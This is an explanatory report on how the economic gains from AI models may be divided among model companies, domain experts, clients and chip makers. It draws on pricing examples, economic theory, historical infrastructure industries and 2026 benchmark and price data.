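# Who gains when AI models are widely available: domain experts or a few AI companies

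## The question and the two futures

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude can draft a contract, summarise a patient's notes or write software when someone describes the job in ordinary words. A few firms train these models at great expense and sell access to anyone with a payment card. Other developers publish models that people can download and run themselves. A village accountant can now use much the same tool as a multinational bank, often for a few dollars a task.

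If the tool saves time, somebody benefits, but not necessarily the person using it. The accountant may finish the same work in half the hours and charge the same fee. Competition from other accountants may push the fee down, so that the clients gain. Or the company that makes the model may raise its price until it keeps most of the saving. Economists call the total benefit of a technology value creation, and the part that a given party keeps value capture. The dispute over who gains from AI is mostly about value capture.

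The two groups that could gain are domain experts, along with the firms that employ them, and model companies. Domain experts are people with trained knowledge of a field other than AI, such as nurses, tax advisers and machinists. Model companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and sell general-purpose AI models.

### Two futures

In the first future, a few model companies own the capable models and collect most of the gain. Their best models do professional work visibly better than anything cheaper, so a law firm whose rivals use one has to buy it too, at close to whatever price the seller asks. Lawyers keep their jobs and their expertise, but most of what the model saves them goes to paying for it.

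This will last only if competition among the sellers doesn't drive the price down. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, an analysis from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gave two reasons to think it won't. In their experience, cheaper models are still noticeably worse at real knowledge work. Compute (the chips, data centres and power that train and run models) is also so scarce that no single model company can serve the whole market, which leaves each with little reason to undercut the others.

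In the second future, good models are cheap and everywhere, and the gain goes to people who know what to do with them. Models have become a commodity, so similar that buyers choose by price. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable computers can download and run, hold prices down even for people who never use them, because a model company that charges too much loses customers to them. Something similar happened to the companies that laid optical fibre in the late 1990s. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, reports that capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and roughly $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Most of the benefit went to the industries and applications that used the network.

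In this second future, the ability to turn a model's output into a result that holds up stays scarce. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, give the example of a tax authority that wants AI to flag fraud. Existing models can already cross-check the declarations. But every decision against a taxpayer needs a legal justification and can be appealed, and a better model helps only a little with that.

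Whether experts gain from cheap models depends on whether their knowledge is a complement to the model, which becomes more valuable as the model gets cheaper, or a substitute, which becomes less valuable. A tax adviser's judgement is a complement if a model drafts the return but somebody still has to know which deductions will survive an audit, and a substitute if the model can predict that too. *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) gives radiologists as a hopeful example, arguing that demand for them keeps growing even though AI now helps to read scans, because reading scans is one task within the care of a patient. Huang was chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia when he wrote it, and Nvidia sells more chips if people believe this, which is a reason to check the claim profession by profession.

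### One payment, from the client down to the chip

Suppose a shop owner pays a tax adviser $600 for the year's accounts and tax return. The fee and quantities are illustrative, but the token price and profit margins come from published estimates and accounts.

The adviser does part of the job with a tax program that reads the receipts and drafts the return. The program comes from an application company, a firm whose product runs mostly on models trained by other firms. If the subscription works out to $20 a return, the adviser has $580 left to cover time, rent and insurance.

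To produce the draft, the program sends the documents to a model, which returns text. Model companies bill by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Nishball and colleagues estimated that Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, cost about $0.99 per million tokens on long, multi-step jobs. That is far below its list price of $5 per million tokens sent in and $25 per million produced, because most tokens in such jobs are earlier text that the model rereads, which is billed at a steep discount. If the return takes four million tokens, the application company pays about $4 and has $16 left for staff, sales and profit.

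The model company now has to pay for compute. The same analysts estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models was over 70% in the spring. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so at most $1.20 of the $4 goes to compute. The remaining $2.80 or more has to pay for research, training the next model and everything else, and lately it has not been enough. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported operating expenses of $17.5 billion against revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic mainly blamed the high price of compute bought at short notice, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

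The $1.20 goes to a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rents out data centres full of computers. (Some model companies also run their own data centres.) The cloud company spends the money on electricity, buildings and chips. If half goes on chips from Nvidia, Nvidia receives 60 cents and keeps about 45 after the cost of making the chips. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to late October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

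Huang divides the business into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. His list leaves out the adviser and the shop owner, the two people in the example who handle most of the money.

The split also depends on whether an application company buys a model from its maker or through a cloud company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used to receive about 20% of the revenue when customers bought its models through Microsoft, and it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. The operating margin of Amazon's cloud business rose by about two percentage points within one quarter, which Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) attributed largely to customers buying Anthropic's Claude through Amazon.

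Whether the application company could send its $4 to a different model company depends on its switching cost, which is the money, time or quality a customer loses by changing supplier. A customer is locked in when that cost is high enough for the supplier to raise prices. Changing supplier is fairly easy for a firm that only sends text and gets text back, but it may be very hard for one whose records, staff habits and automated procedures have all developed around one supplier's product.

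These sums show who receives revenue, but they don't identify who gains from AI, because the adviser was already receiving most of the $580 before AI arrived. AI has changed how long the work takes. If a return that took six hours now takes three, the winner is whoever ends up with the value of the three hours saved, and any of the parties could get it by changing a price.

### Who holds which view

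Investors have bet that the owner of the best model captures the value. In *The commoditization of AI models and compute*, written for RBC Wealth Management, Frawley (2026) described the prevailing view as being that model builders and compute owners will keep most of the value AI creates, and then questioned it. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026), about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

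Multiplying by four in this way gives a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Companies calculate it differently. Anthropic reportedly takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income (Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison 2026). When a firm is growing fast, its run rate differs widely from a year's actual revenue. Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's run rate above $44 billion at the start of May 2026, a month after it had closed a quarter with $4.8 billion of actual revenue. The growth is still real. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye 2026) found that OpenAI's run rate had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion.

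The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo think the investors are wrong. In their view, model companies are squeezed between customers who can switch at once and suppliers who face almost no competition, so the gains go instead to the chip suppliers and to those who put models to work.

Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, both at Princeton, agree that selling access to models alone is a poor business. But they expect the model companies to escape it by selling products and services that customers find hard to leave, including AI "digital workers".

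Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that companies must keep their expertise in systems they own, so that they can switch models without losing it, and that society will not tolerate a few models taking all the value. He makes this argument in "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", an essay of 14 June 2026 that he posted on a personal blog. Climateer Invest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduces a long extract. People sometimes confuse the essay with an interview Nadella gave to the Wall Street Journal, which The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* covers. For example, Bersin's *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* treats the interview's headline, "We Can't Let AI Giants Eat the Economy", as the title of an article by Nadella.

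Nadella has a stake in this. *Satya's Convenient Truth* points out that Microsoft already owns the software many employees work in and the systems that hold their data, so it would benefit if models were interchangeable. Ojha, who wrote the piece, thinks Nadella is probably right anyway. SemiAnalysis also has an interest, since it spends heavily on Claude and sells research to investors in the industry.

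### Other winners, and other kinds of concentration

The two futures leave out some likely winners, beginning with clients. If every tax adviser has the same cheap model and much the same training, they will undercut one another, and the shop owner who would have paid $600 pays $400. The $200 difference between what the buyer would have paid and did pay is called consumer surplus. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the new value to reach users as consumer surplus, though they count businesses as well as households as users. Consumer surplus is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in company accounts.

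Chip makers can win in both futures, because cheap models and expensive ones run on the same hardware. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to late October 2026 and a profit of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents on each dollar of sales. Over nearly the same months, Anthropic spent about $1.03 for each dollar it took in. Even so, Nishball and colleagues argue that Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures its chips, charge well below what buyers would pay. If they are right, the model companies earn part of their money because the chip makers have chosen not to charge more, and the chip makers could later raise their prices.

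The two futures can also coexist. Narayanan and Kapur describe a forecast by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in which customers at the leading edge of knowledge work pay high premiums for the best products while everyone else settles for open models. A patent litigator could be in the first future while a school administrator is in the second. Gains on the expert side may also go to organisations rather than to the experts they employ. When a hospital saves money by reorganising its work around a model, it may share none of the gain with the nurses whose knowledge made the reorganisation possible.

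People who worry that AI will be "concentrated" may mean several things, including concentrated profits and concentrated control of the technology. Profits and control can belong to different people. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company, owned by the seven co-founders, that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. It also describes a trust with no financial stake that can appoint the majority of the board. Investors own the profits but have fairly little control. Control could also stay concentrated if profits were thin, because three model companies that barely broke even could still decide who gets access to their best models.

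The third meaning is political power. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that a winner-take-all market gives a few corporations influence as well as money, which they say conflicts with democratic principles. Several of these researchers work at Martian, which builds software for spreading queries across many models, so they would also gain from a less concentrated market. Governments could also gain power. Grogan (2026) holds in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that models are already a commodity and that application companies are taking over the profits, but expects governments to take charge of the technology. Open-weight models would help them, since no supplier can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded. Grogan's premise that open models have caught up with the best is much disputed, but it is possible that profit will be spread more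 widely than power.

Anyone judging the matter for a particular profession, firm or country has nine questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. Who keeps the gain from a given piece of work, once everyone in the chain has adjusted their prices?
2. Have the models become interchangeable, so that a buyer could change supplier without much loss?
3. What do the model companies earn, and what do they need to earn to repay the money that has gone into them?
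4. Does knowing a field make the same model more useful?
5. If it does, are the experts paid more for it?
6. Can a model company copy the expertise into the model, from documents, from records of work or from experts it hires?
7. Can a firm that builds on another company's model hold on to its customers and its margins?
8. Are the model companies moving into the experts' own business?
9. Which events would overturn the answer?

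## Working out who keeps the gain from a piece of work

A self-employed adviser might sell a written report, such as a valuation of a small business, for $2,000. The report takes her ten hours, and she could earn $150 an hour doing something else. She gives up $1,500 to write it, so selling it leaves her $500 better off.

She then starts using an AI model, which reads the client's documents and drafts the routine parts. She checks the draft and writes the conclusions herself. The work now takes four hours and $20 of tokens, so the cost of producing the report falls from $1,500 to $620. The difference of $880 is the gain from AI on this piece of work. (This assumes the report is as good as before. If AI drafts let through one extra mistake in every fifty reports, and a mistake costs her $10,000 to put right, she should deduct $200.)

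The price the client pays affects who keeps the gain but not its size. Who keeps it depends mostly on how easily each party could replace the others.

If few people can write such a report and several companies sell models that help with it, the adviser keeps the $880. Her clients can't get the report cheaper elsewhere, so the price stays at $2,000. If a model company charged her much more than $20, she would switch to another. She used to earn $200 for each hour of work and now earns $495.

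If many advisers have the same tool, one who is short of work will offer the report for $1,900, another will offer it for $1,800, and the price will keep falling until it has dropped by the whole $880. At $1,120, each adviser is again $500 better off per report, and the client keeps the gain. The adviser's hourly earnings have still risen, to $275. But she now receives $1,100 per report after paying for the tokens, down from $2,000, so she is as well off as before only if she can sell the six hours she has saved for $150 each. If she can't sell any of them, she earns $900 less than before.

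The price could fall below $1,120 if whatever let her make $500 on a report, such as a good reputation, is now worth less. For example, if her clients think in hourly rates and keep paying $200 an hour, they pay $820 for four hours plus tokens. The client then gains $1,180, including $300 that the adviser used to make.

Now suppose one company owns the only model that can do the job. Using it saves the adviser six hours, worth $900 to her, so the company can charge her up to $900 before she goes back to the old method. At that price, the client still pays $2,000, the adviser is still $500 better off per report, and the model company keeps the $900 gain. Competition among advisers doesn't lower the client's price here, because each would pay $900 for the model on top of $600 in time, the same $1,500 as before AI.

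Finally, suppose a model can do the work without an adviser. The client sends it the documents and receives a finished report, at a cost of perhaps $50 in tokens. The adviser loses the fee but has ten hours to sell elsewhere. If several companies offer such a model, competition brings the price down to around $50. If only one does, it can charge just under $1,500. It can't charge more while there are still advisers who can do the work by hand, because one of them would offer to do it instead.

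| Situation | Client pays | Model company receives | Adviser earns above the value of her time | Client saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $2,000 | nothing | $500 | – |
| Few advisers, many models | $2,000 | $20 | $1,380 | nothing |
| Many advisers, many models | $1,120 | $20 | $500 | $880 |
| One model with no rival | $2,000 | up to $900 | $500 | nothing |
| No adviser needed, many models | about $50 | about $50 | nothing | about $1,950 |
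| No adviser needed, one model | just under $1,500 | just under $1,500 | nothing | just over $500 |

### Why prices fall to cost

The theory behind the low price of tokens is Bertrand competition. If two companies sell identical models at a 70% gross margin, $20 of tokens costs each of them $6 to produce. When one charges $20, the other can take all its customers by charging $19. The first can then charge $18, and neither has a reason to stop until the price reaches $6.

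Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate profits, while most people would expect that to take many. At $6, neither company recovers any of its training costs. But those costs are the same however many tokens a company sells, so they give neither company a reason to turn down a sale at $6.01.

The result depends on strict conditions, which Narayanan and Kapur examine for AI. Customers must regard the products as the same and be able to check that they are. The sellers need similar costs, because one that could produce the tokens for $4 could charge $5.99 and keep the whole market at a profit. Each also needs enough capacity to serve everybody, since customers must pay the more expensive seller when the cheaper one is full. The sellers must be free to change their prices and must not agree, openly or tacitly, to keep them up. Customers must also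 be able to switch with little expense or effort. Narayanan and Kapur think selling access to models meets these conditions unusually well, though that is disputed.

The same reasoning applies to advisers, who differ from model companies mainly in having less capacity. An adviser who works forty hours a week can write four reports by hand. When the cheapest adviser is booked up, a client has to pay a more expensive one, which is one reason professional fees rarely fall to cost.

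AI loosens that limit. A hundred advisers who could write 400 reports a week can now write 1,000. If clients still want only 400, 40 advisers could do all the work, and the other 60 would have reason to cut their prices. A profession can therefore go from keeping the $880 to passing it on to clients without anyone new entering the field. Whether that happens depends on how many more reports people want when reports get cheaper, and on whether clients see one adviser's work as a fair replacement for another's.

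### The scarce thing beside the model

Competition explains why some parties can't keep the gain. To explain who can, economists usually start from a 1986 paper by David Teece on why inventors so often lose the profit to others. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, uses the CAT scanner as an example. The British company EMI developed the scanner and launched it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing because the scanner was far more complicated than their usual equipment, and EMI was poor at providing both. General Electric and Technicare already had experienced sales and service teams, and they were able to work out how the scanner functioned and build their own scanners. EMI had lost the lead by 1978. The following year, its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of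 the scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover.

Teece's explanation begins with how easily others can copy an invention. Patents and secrecy protect some inventions well, such as the formula for a cola syrup, but he thought strong protection was the exception. When copying is easy, the profit depends on complementary assets, the other things a seller needs to turn the invention into sales. Some of these are generic. Plenty of factories can make running shoes, so the designer of a new shoe can hire one on good terms. Others are specialised and hard to obtain, as the hospital service teams were. If the invention is easy to copy and the specialised asset is scarce, the asset's owner can take most of the profit and, Teece thought, in rare cases all of it.

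In the adviser's case, rival model companies are in EMI's position. They have something valuable, but customers can get much the same thing elsewhere. Whether the adviser keeps the gain depends on owning something like the service teams. Knowing the standard rules of valuation probably doesn't count any more, since every model can supply them. Years of knowledge about one client's business might count, and so might a signature that a bank or a court will accept.

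Teece's argument therefore favours domain experts only where they own the scarce asset, and often somebody else does. The owner could be the software company that holds the client's accounts, or the partnership whose name is on the report. Personal computers were easy to make in the 1980s, and Teece quoted an industry insider who thought power and profit lay with retailers, because there were too many manufacturers for the available shelf space. Data may also be the scarce asset. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect model companies to find it hard to profit from what AI learns in fields such as machine-tool manufacturing, where users keep full control of their data.

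Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, extended the argument to technologies that many industries use, such as electricity, lasers and, potentially, AI. He concluded that their pioneers typically get only a tiny fraction of the value, partly because most of it arises in businesses they don't own. He has always advised inventors to acquire the scarce asset when they can, by building it, buying it or finding a partner. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, looked for signs that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this. If a model helps a drug company find a medicine, the model company might collect only token fees, or it might also negotiate royalties, payments when the drug passes each stage of development, or a share in the business. Public documents show both companies pursuing arrangements beyond selling access, but mostly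 leave out the financial terms.

### When each side needs the other

How the parties divide the gain, so far fixed at $880, can also change its size, because an adviser who earns nothing from checking the model's draft has no reason to check it well. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this problem mathematically with two players, a generalist that makes a general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it to one field.

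They play in three steps:

1. The two bargain over how to share the revenue. The generalist will receive a fraction δ, and the specialist the rest.
2. The generalist pays to develop the technology to a performance level α₀.
3. The specialist pays to improve it from α₀ to α₁, and the finished product goes on sale.

Each player ends up with its share of the revenue minus its own costs:

Generalist: U_G = δ · r(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)

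Specialist: U_D = (1 − δ) · r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀)

Here r(α₁) is the revenue from a product with performance α₁, φ₀ is the generalist's development cost, and φ₁ is the cost of the specialist's improvements.

Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards. The specialist already knows its share when it starts work, so it will go on improving the product until a further improvement would cost more than it brings in. The generalist can foresee this, and chooses its own investment in the same way. In the simplest version, revenue equals performance, and each player's cost rises with the square of what it adds: c₀α₀² for the generalist and c₁(α₁ − α₀)² for the specialist. The finished product then has performance

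α₁ = δ/(2c₀) + (1 − δ)/(2c₁)

where δ/(2c₀) is the generalist's contribution and (1 − δ)/(2c₁) is the specialist's. A player contributes more when its share is larger and its costs are lower.

A player with complete power over the deal may therefore still choose to share the revenue. Suppose c₀ is 1 and c₁ is 0.5, so improvements cost the specialist less than the generalist, with money measured in millions of dollars. If the generalist insists on all the revenue, the specialist does nothing, the product earns $500,000, and the generalist makes $250,000 after costs. If the generalist asks for two-thirds, the specialist improves the product and revenue rises to $667,000. After costs, the generalist then makes $333,000, the most it can, and the specialist makes $167,000. In general, if the specialist's costs are lower than the generalist's, the generalist's best share is c₀/(2c₀ − c₁), which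 never falls below half. If the specialist's costs are the same or higher, the generalist takes all the revenue.

When neither side can dictate the terms, there is usually a range of deals that both prefer to walking away. Laufer and colleagues compared several standard rules for choosing one of these deals, including John Nash's, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' profits. Most of the rules gave both sides a share even if one had far higher costs, because either could make the product fail by leaving. The researchers offer these rules as prescriptions for a reasonable split, not as predictions of what companies will do.

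The game fits a hospital group negotiating a joint product with a model company better than it fits the adviser. It has only one generalist and one specialist per field, so nobody faces a rival. The adviser pays a list price, and if she stops using the model, its maker loses $20. In an extended version with several fields, some specialists sell the generalist's technology without improving it. Laufer and colleagues call them free-riders. They can do well in the game, but in a real profession a second free-rider could sell the same thing for less.

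### What the builders of earlier industries kept

Narayanan and Kapur compared AI with six older industries that needed huge investment: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. Companies in the first four generally kept little of the value they created. Airlines have connected the world's businesses for eighty years, but their net margins are typically 2–4%, often too little to cover the cost of their capital. The telecoms companies' fibre boom ended in the crash described earlier. American railways returned an estimated 15% a year on their capital up to 1860, including indirect benefits, but many went bankrupt after capacity caught up with demand, so a young industry's early profits may not last.

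Cloud companies and the chip manufacturer TSMC are the exceptions, and neither met all of Bertrand's conditions. Cloud companies made leaving expensive by charging customers to move data out, signing them to minimum spending commitments, and offering services that customers would have to rebuild elsewhere. TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips.

The most careful estimate of the split is for American railways. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) used nineteenth-century census data to estimate how the railways affected county manufacturing by improving access to markets, then used an economic model to estimate how much poorer the country would have been in 1890 without them. They put the annual benefit to society at 48% of the $8 billion invested in the network, and estimated that the railway companies kept 7% of that benefit. In a lecture, *Amplified Gains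 from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, Hornbeck (2025) put society's return at roughly ten times the railways' own.

These estimates depend on how many people would have immigrated without the railways. If fewer people had come, the loss in national productivity would have been 27%. If the population had been the same, the loss would have been 5.5%, and the railways' share of the benefit would look considerably larger.

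Mihir Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, accepts that the builders of earlier infrastructure kept little of the gain but doubts that AI will follow the same pattern. He thinks regulation was largely what held the older industries back. Railways had to charge reasonable rates based on weight and distance, and couldn't ask a farmer for a share of the harvest. Regulators also stopped them from extending their dominance into their customers' businesses. Electricity companies also had regulated rates. Model companies and the cloud companies allied with them face no such limits.

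Regulation doesn't explain the railways' 7% share very well, because that figure is for 1890, when they were still largely free to charge what they liked. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but by Kshirsagar's own account the constraints didn't take effect for nearly two decades. American airlines have also set their own fares since 1978 without becoming very profitable. Regulation is a better explanation for electricity, where each company had a regional monopoly and customers would otherwise have had little protection.

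Kshirsagar gives two further reasons that would hold even without regulation. The older companies couldn't see what their customers were doing with the service, and would have found it hard to take over the work themselves. An electricity company knew how many kilowatt-hours a factory used, but not which of its products made money or how to run it. Companies that sell AI can often see which applications use the most tokens, and some already sell competing software. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue that the important contest is over applications, where companies can lock customers in while prices are low, so that cheap models would come too late to help those customers. If they are right, we can learn about the price of tokens from the history of fibre and railways, but rather little about the price of finished work.

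Society may also gain less from a crash. Kshirsagar points out that railway track and fibre stayed useful for decades after their owners went bankrupt, whereas he estimates that AI chips stay useful for one to three years. But he thinks open-weight models could survive a crash and stay useful, as cheap fibre did.

The broadest estimate, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, covers most of the American economy. In 2004, he estimated that firms kept about 2.2% of the benefit of the new technology they introduced as extra profit between 1948 and 2001. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to individual industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

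This is an average over half a century of inventions, most of which rivals could copy, so it can't predict what will happen to any particular company, but it is a starting point. Anyone who expects model companies to keep a third of the gains from AI is predicting about fifteen times the historical average, and ought to be able to say which scarce asset will make that possible. A small share can still be a lot of money if the gains are big enough.

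### Revenue isn't value, and willingness to pay isn't price

A model company's revenue doesn't measure the value its models create, though people who follow the AI industry often treat it as if it did. The adviser in the example saves the same six hours whether she pays $20 or $900 for the model, so a 45-fold rise in the company's revenue from her may mean only that it has lost its rivals. Revenue can also fall while the value stays the same. When competition between advisers lowers the price of a report to $1,120, spending on reports falls by 44% and the trade seems to be in decline, even though clients get everything they got before.

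Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay rather than go without. For the adviser it is $900, the amount the model saves her, but a company can charge her close to that only if nobody else will sell her a model for $20. Narayanan and Kapur expect willingness to pay for AI to become enormous, but they doubt that model companies will get much of it by selling access alone.

Even a company with no rivals would struggle to collect the full $900, because it doesn't know how much each customer saves and sells tokens to most of them at the same price. Suppose that for every adviser who saves $900 on a job, there are four bookkeepers who save $300 on a job of the same length. Charging $300 a job would bring in $1,500 from all five, compared with $900 from the adviser alone if the company charged $900, so it does better by charging $300, and the adviser keeps $600. Charging for results would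 avoid this problem, but somebody has to measure them. Narayanan and Kapur point out that a company that charges for each customer complaint it resolves has a reason to close complaints without fixing them, and its customers have a reason to put several problems into one complaint.

Adding up what each existing customer saves can also miss part of the gain. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that using canals, rivers and wagons instead of railways would have cost America only 2.7% of national income. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think this leaves out most of the benefit. When the railways were being built, manufacturers were spending about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales, which suggests that many factories were smaller than they should have been. Once the railways opened up new markets, the factories grew, and the country gained the difference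 between what the extra goods were worth and what they cost to make.

A lower price can similarly bring the adviser new customers. Suppose a report is worth $1,400 to a small firm. The firm won't buy at $2,000, but at $1,120 it buys and comes out $280 ahead, while the adviser makes her usual $500. Their combined gain of $780 is on top of the $880 saved on each report she was already selling, and it happens only if the price falls. If she keeps the price at $2,000, or a single model company charges her $900 per report, the firm doesn't get the report.

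## Checking whether models have become interchangeable

The adviser pays $20 for her tokens rather than several hundred because she could switch to another model company. Whether she really could depends on what the rival models can do, what they cost and how hard it is to switch. Plenty of data on all three appeared in 2026, and people have used it to support opposite conclusions.

Most of the evidence compares closed models with open-weight ones. Only the developer of a closed model and its chosen partners can sell access to it, whereas anyone can sell access to an open-weight model. If open-weight models are as good as closed ones, buyers have dozens of sellers to choose from.

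### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They take the best open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

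That number was 64 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model or a revised score changes the starting date. Release-day figures, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B or 130 for DeepSeek-R1, therefore make open-weight models look closer than they are on an average day.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. In points, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are rough estimates. Epoch puts Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, between 148 and 159, and GPT-5.5, released the same week, between 155 and 166.

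The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. In the spring, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that another Chinese model, released in June, was similar in overall ability to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 through the same ones, and a person who picked only one row of the results could defend almost any conclusion:

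| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | public | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | public | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | public | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | private | 41.7% | 78.0% |

Both models get nearly all the mathematics questions right, so that test can't distinguish them. Models may also have trained on public questions or close copies of them. CAISI wrote PortBench and has kept it private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

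In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index so that 60% of it uses private questions or withheld answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests also differ from the old ones in subject and probably in difficulty, so leaked questions may not explain the whole change. Only weeks before the rebuild, Mozilla, which makes open-source software, had used the 3-point gap to claim in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models had caught up.

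The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyber attack and defence, and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, also found an earlier Moonshot model significantly below the newest closed models.

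A trend drawn from a single index can mislead. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026), founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin meant this half as a joke, and then repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests. The average lag across them was flat, at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's count.

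In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging all models by one set of benchmarks, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era. They also argue that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for anything economically valuable when it drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

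Open models' lag of three to eight months matters only for jobs that the best closed models couldn't do three to eight months ago. Mozilla's researchers tried to identify those jobs using data on the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. They estimated the lag at 4.4 months and concluded that both open and closed models can handle tasks of under eight hours. The tasks in the data are mostly software work, so this is a weak guide to valuation reports, but it suggests that the gap matters more for longer tasks. The gap probably doesn't matter to an accountant who wants receipts sorted, but it probably does to a firm that wants a model to run a two-day investigation unattended.

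### What the same quality costs

If models are becoming interchangeable, the price of a given quality should fall quickly, and it does. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites two estimates of the yearly fall, about 10-fold and about 13-fold. GPT-3-quality text cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024.

The cuts of summer 2026 were unusually steep. OpenAI had introduced a small model called GPT-5.6 Luna in June. On 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80% and left its flagship, Sol, alone, as Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) reported. In September it replaced Luna with a better model at half the price or less. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, has OpenAI's confirmation that the new prices are permanent. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives a dated history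 of the changes, from which these list prices come (dollars per million tokens, first for text sent in and then for text produced):

| Line of models | June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 |
| Anthropic Fable | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |

OpenAI also released a new top model in September, GPT-6 Astra, at the same $10 and $50 as Fable, which is a hundred times the price of Luna. That is well above what OpenAI charged for its best model in June, so the price of the best model on sale rose while everything below it got cheaper.

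Even among the top models, the price of a given level of quality fell quickly. On 22 September, less than three weeks after Astra came out, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. A week later, OpenAI undercut its own Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10. On the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 5.5 scored 58, Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. A buyer could therefore get slightly more than Astra's score for 40% of its price, or slightly less for 20%.

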